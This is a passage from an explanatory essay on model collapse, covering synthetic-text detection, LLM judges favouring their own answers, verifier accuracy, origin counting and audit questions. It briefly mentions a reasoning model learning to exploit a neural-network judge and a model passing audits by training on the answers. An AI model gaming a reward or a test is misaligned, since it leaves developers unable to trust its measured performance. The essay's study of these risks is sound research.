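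Ordinary legal and medical writing is repetitive too. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, SynthSentry flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. Setting the threshold on a separate, larger sample for each field lowered this to about 4%. Most of these "clean" documents came from templates, so the rates for real contracts and patient notes could differ.

The team then tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn facts. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% synthetic, removed the parts that scored as most suspicious and trained a small model on the rest. Without any removal, the model learned at least seven of the facts, so removal could help it learn at most one more. Removing 75% of the collection deleted some of the documents that contained the facts, and the model learned only six in one version and five in the other.

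Screening is also slow. Without a graphics processor, it took 3,700 to 7,000 hours of processor time per billion tokens. Running the three language models only on borderline text would cut this by about 62%.

### Correcting the judge

A developer can target premise 2 by making judges less biased. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to stop judges from recognising their own answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained their reasoning. Each then compared its answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

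In one experiment, replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own and more likely to choose the correct answer. The same replacements had much less effect when another model judged the answers, so a drop in the answers' quality probably doesn't explain the change.

But removing more of the difference in style, by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer in the judge's own style, increased harmful self-preference. Mahbub and Feng conclude that a judge that can't use style to choose between answers relies more on whether it agrees with them. If a judge's own answer is that the sealant lasts 30 years, rewriting the data sheet in the judge's style won't lead it to accept "ten years".

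Some of the original bias may also have come from hard questions. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment with their control for difficulty. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers by 6 to 8 percentage points, but the two smallest judges did not favour theirs, so hiding authorship can't do much for them.

Another approach changes the judge's internal activity. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B's activity when it judged news summaries fairly and when it wrongly favoured its own. Three other models decided which summaries were better. The researchers used the difference in activity to calculate a correction, called a *steering vector*, and added it to the model's activity while it judged.

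The best vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes. Reminding the judge about self-preference reversed none, and fine-tuning it on examples of good judgements reversed 49%. But the vectors also reversed 47% to 93% of the votes in which the judge had correctly preferred its own summary.

Suppose that out of 100 votes, a judge wrongly favours its own text in 30, rightly favours it in 40 and rightly favours the other model's text in 30. The vector that did least damage to justified self-preference would correct most of the 30 biased votes, but wrong votes would still rise to about 35 because it also reversed half of the correct votes for the other model. Fine-tuning would reduce wrong votes from 30 to about 22.

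A developer could use a judge from another model family instead. If two judges each miss a share $m$ of errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two judges each miss 20% of errors, both miss 4% of them when their misses are independent, 13.6% when the correlation between their misses, $\rho$, is 0.6, and 20% when they always miss the same errors. A second judge therefore helps less when its errors overlap with the first's, and many models share errors.

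A judge can also be too different from the writer. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 write news summaries and kept those with the lowest perplexity, meaning the most predictable text, under a fine-tuned Llama 3. Training on these worked no better than training on randomly chosen summaries, although Llama 3 was the better summariser. Using Llama 2 to select summaries by the same method worked better. The team suggests that Llama 2 picked summaries that were easy to learn from. Both models come from Meta, and low perplexity is a poor substitute for a reasoned verdict, so this isn't a full test of a judge from another family. Yunzhen Feng told Communications of the ACM that combining several models' assessments, and adding human ones, improves the selection.

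### How good does a verifier need to be?

If an outside check chooses the training data, the model's own preferences no longer do, which removes premise 3. Feng and colleagues worked out how accurate the check, or *verifier*, must be. Let $p$ be the share of synthetic answers that are wrong, $\phi$ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple model that sorts items into two classes and has unlimited data, training succeeds if

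$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

This is the same as $(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi$, so right answers must outnumber wrong ones among those the verifier keeps. If 60% of answers are wrong, a verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones is good enough, because the threshold is 75% wrong answers. If it still kept 90% of right answers but kept 70% of wrong ones, the threshold would fall to 56% and the verifier would not be good enough. In this idealised case, the trained model is perfectly accurate below the threshold and always wrong above it.

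An average over many subjects can hide a failure in one of them. In the earlier example of a model that grades its own answers about the sealant, the threshold would be 18%, but 95% of the answers were wrong. If 10% of the model's answers across all subjects were wrong, it would pass the test on average but fail it on the sealant.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. Its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. The candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that close only 19.2% of the time, so the model often produced a good answer that its own probabilities did not pick out.

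A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model began to beat the original when the verifier kept every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones. The formula was too pessimistic here. Because about 80% of the original model's answers were wrong, it would have required a much stricter verifier.

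### What happens over many rounds

Repeated training can turn a small bias in the verifier into a lasting error. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simple statistical model, that repeated training on verified data moves the model's estimate towards the verifier's. Suppose a sealant lasts ten years, the verifier's estimate is 12, and each round of training halves the gap between the two estimates. A model that starts at 20 years moves to 16, 14 and 13, and keeps approaching 12. A model that starts at 10.5 moves to 11.25 and then about 11.6, so the same verifier makes it less accurate.

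Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then, for 40 rounds, on its own output filtered by a verifier. Verifiers trained on more real images produced larger improvements, while weak ones led to an early plateau or a decline. A verifier can therefore prevent collapse and still reinforce its own mistakes.

Making a verifier stricter can increase the trained model's error, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts an answer only if its error is below a set limit. Lowering the limit makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them, and tends to favour questions that the model already answers well. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, lowering the limit can first reduce the final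 error and then increase it.

The verifier also has to improve as the easy discoveries run out. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, modelled a system that generates ideas, checks them and trains on the accepted ones. Let $M$ be the share of its output that is both new and correct, $U$ the share that is wrong, and $r$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct idea. To keep the share of errors among newly accepted ideas below $f$, the chance of accepting a wrong idea must be at most about

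$$\frac{r\,M\,f}{U(1-f)}$$

With $r = 0.9$, $U = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, the verifier can accept at most 2% of wrong ideas when 10% of the output is new and correct. When that share falls to 0.1%, the limit drops to 0.02%.

### Mathematics compared with medicine and history

Mathematics is unusual in having verifiers that are easy to run and nearly perfect. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker would normally reject a proof that depended on such an error. People still need to check that the code states the same result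 the paper claims to prove.

In medicine, a biopsy or a clinical trial can settle some questions, but it may take years and usually covers only certain patients. A patient's record is a weaker check, because a doctor may have written it with help from the same kind of model. History often has no decisive test. A newly found letter may settle a date, but no experiment can show why a government fell. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) points out that theories of verified training usually assume a verifier that can reliably tell good data from bad. In medicine and history, such a verifier is the hardest part of verified training to obtain.

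### Counting origins instead of copies

Premise 5 is stronger when 400 copies of a claim count as 400 pieces of evidence. If $m$ pages have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent pages they are worth:

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 400 pages that say the sealant lasts 30 years are worth about two independent pages. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help if a chatbot had worded each page differently. A filter would have to group pages by the source of the claim, using clues such as links, publication dates and shared mistakes. Shared mistakes are especially useful because independent writers often agree on the truth but rarely make the same unusual error.

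A search system could group pages that share an origin and retrieve one from each group, or tell the answering model that four of its five pages have the same origin. But the system might wrongly group independent evidence. If two laboratories each measured a life of ten years and used the same chatbot to write their reports, the reports could look like copies. There seems to be no published test of whether counting by origin stops errors from growing over repeated training.

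*FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, which limits what a model can learn from repetition. During training, the model learns nothing from a word it already predicted with a probability above 90%. If 95% of pages have "30 years" and the rest have the correction, "ten", ordinary training would bring the model's probability for "30" to about 95%. Under the new rule, it would settle at about 90%, because above that level the model would learn only from the pages with the correction.

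The team trained two models with about a billion parameters over six stages, rewriting all the old text and adding some new human text at each stage. Llama's final average score on a mixture of tests was 55.5% with the new rule and 52.9% without it. Gemma's scores were 50.8% and 50.0%. The team reports that, with the rule, Llama's memory of facts from its training text took 2.3 times as long to fall below a set level, although the paper's conclusion gives only "over 1.7". The rule doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so a false claim could still reach 90%.

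### Protected sources and audit questions

Developers could also keep a collection of human sources, such as measurements, manuals and original documents, and never remove any of them because of a model's score. Keeping real data alongside synthetic data limits model collapse, but without this rule a quality filter could still gradually discard the sources that contain corrections.

Avestimehr and colleagues provide some theoretical support for protection. In their model, accepted ideas gain probability in every round. Without a fixed reference, a correct idea that the system hasn't yet found can become so improbable that it may never appear. If each round also pulls the system back towards a fixed base distribution $B$, the probability of an idea $x$ never falls below

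$$e^{-C}B(x)$$

When the system starts at the base, $C$ is the strength of the reinforcement divided by the strength of the pull. If $C$ is 2, an idea with a base probability of 1% never falls below 0.14%. If the pull is five times weaker, the floor is about 0.00005%. The theory doesn't describe how real neural networks train. A fixed base also can't supply a fact that it doesn't contain, so people would have to keep adding new sources, and an error in a protected source would be harder to remove.

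Developers could use *audit questions* to check whether the remedies were working. These would be questions that many models get wrong in the same way, such as how long the sealant lasts, with the right answers confirmed by people from outside evidence. Developers would ask every new version the same questions before and after showing it the evidence. If later versions changed their answers less after seeing the same evidence, that would be a sign of lock-in. The set should also include questions on which the common answer is right, or a model could do well just by rejecting common answers.

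Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% would take about 700 questions with two independent samples, and possibly fewer if both versions of the model answered the same questions. The questions would have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers could pass without having corrected similar errors. An audit can cover only errors that someone has already noticed.

### What developers report using

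AI developers describe outside checks most clearly for code and mathematics. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the largest Llama 3 model on code data it had generated did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs and used the results as feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek rewarded an early version of its reasoning model using fixed rules, such as checking whether a maths answer was correct. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because the reasoning model might learn to exploit the judge.

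Google DeepMind reported in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that it had watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot. In a test on nearly 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Shabgahi and colleagues noted a year later that watermarks were still not widely used.
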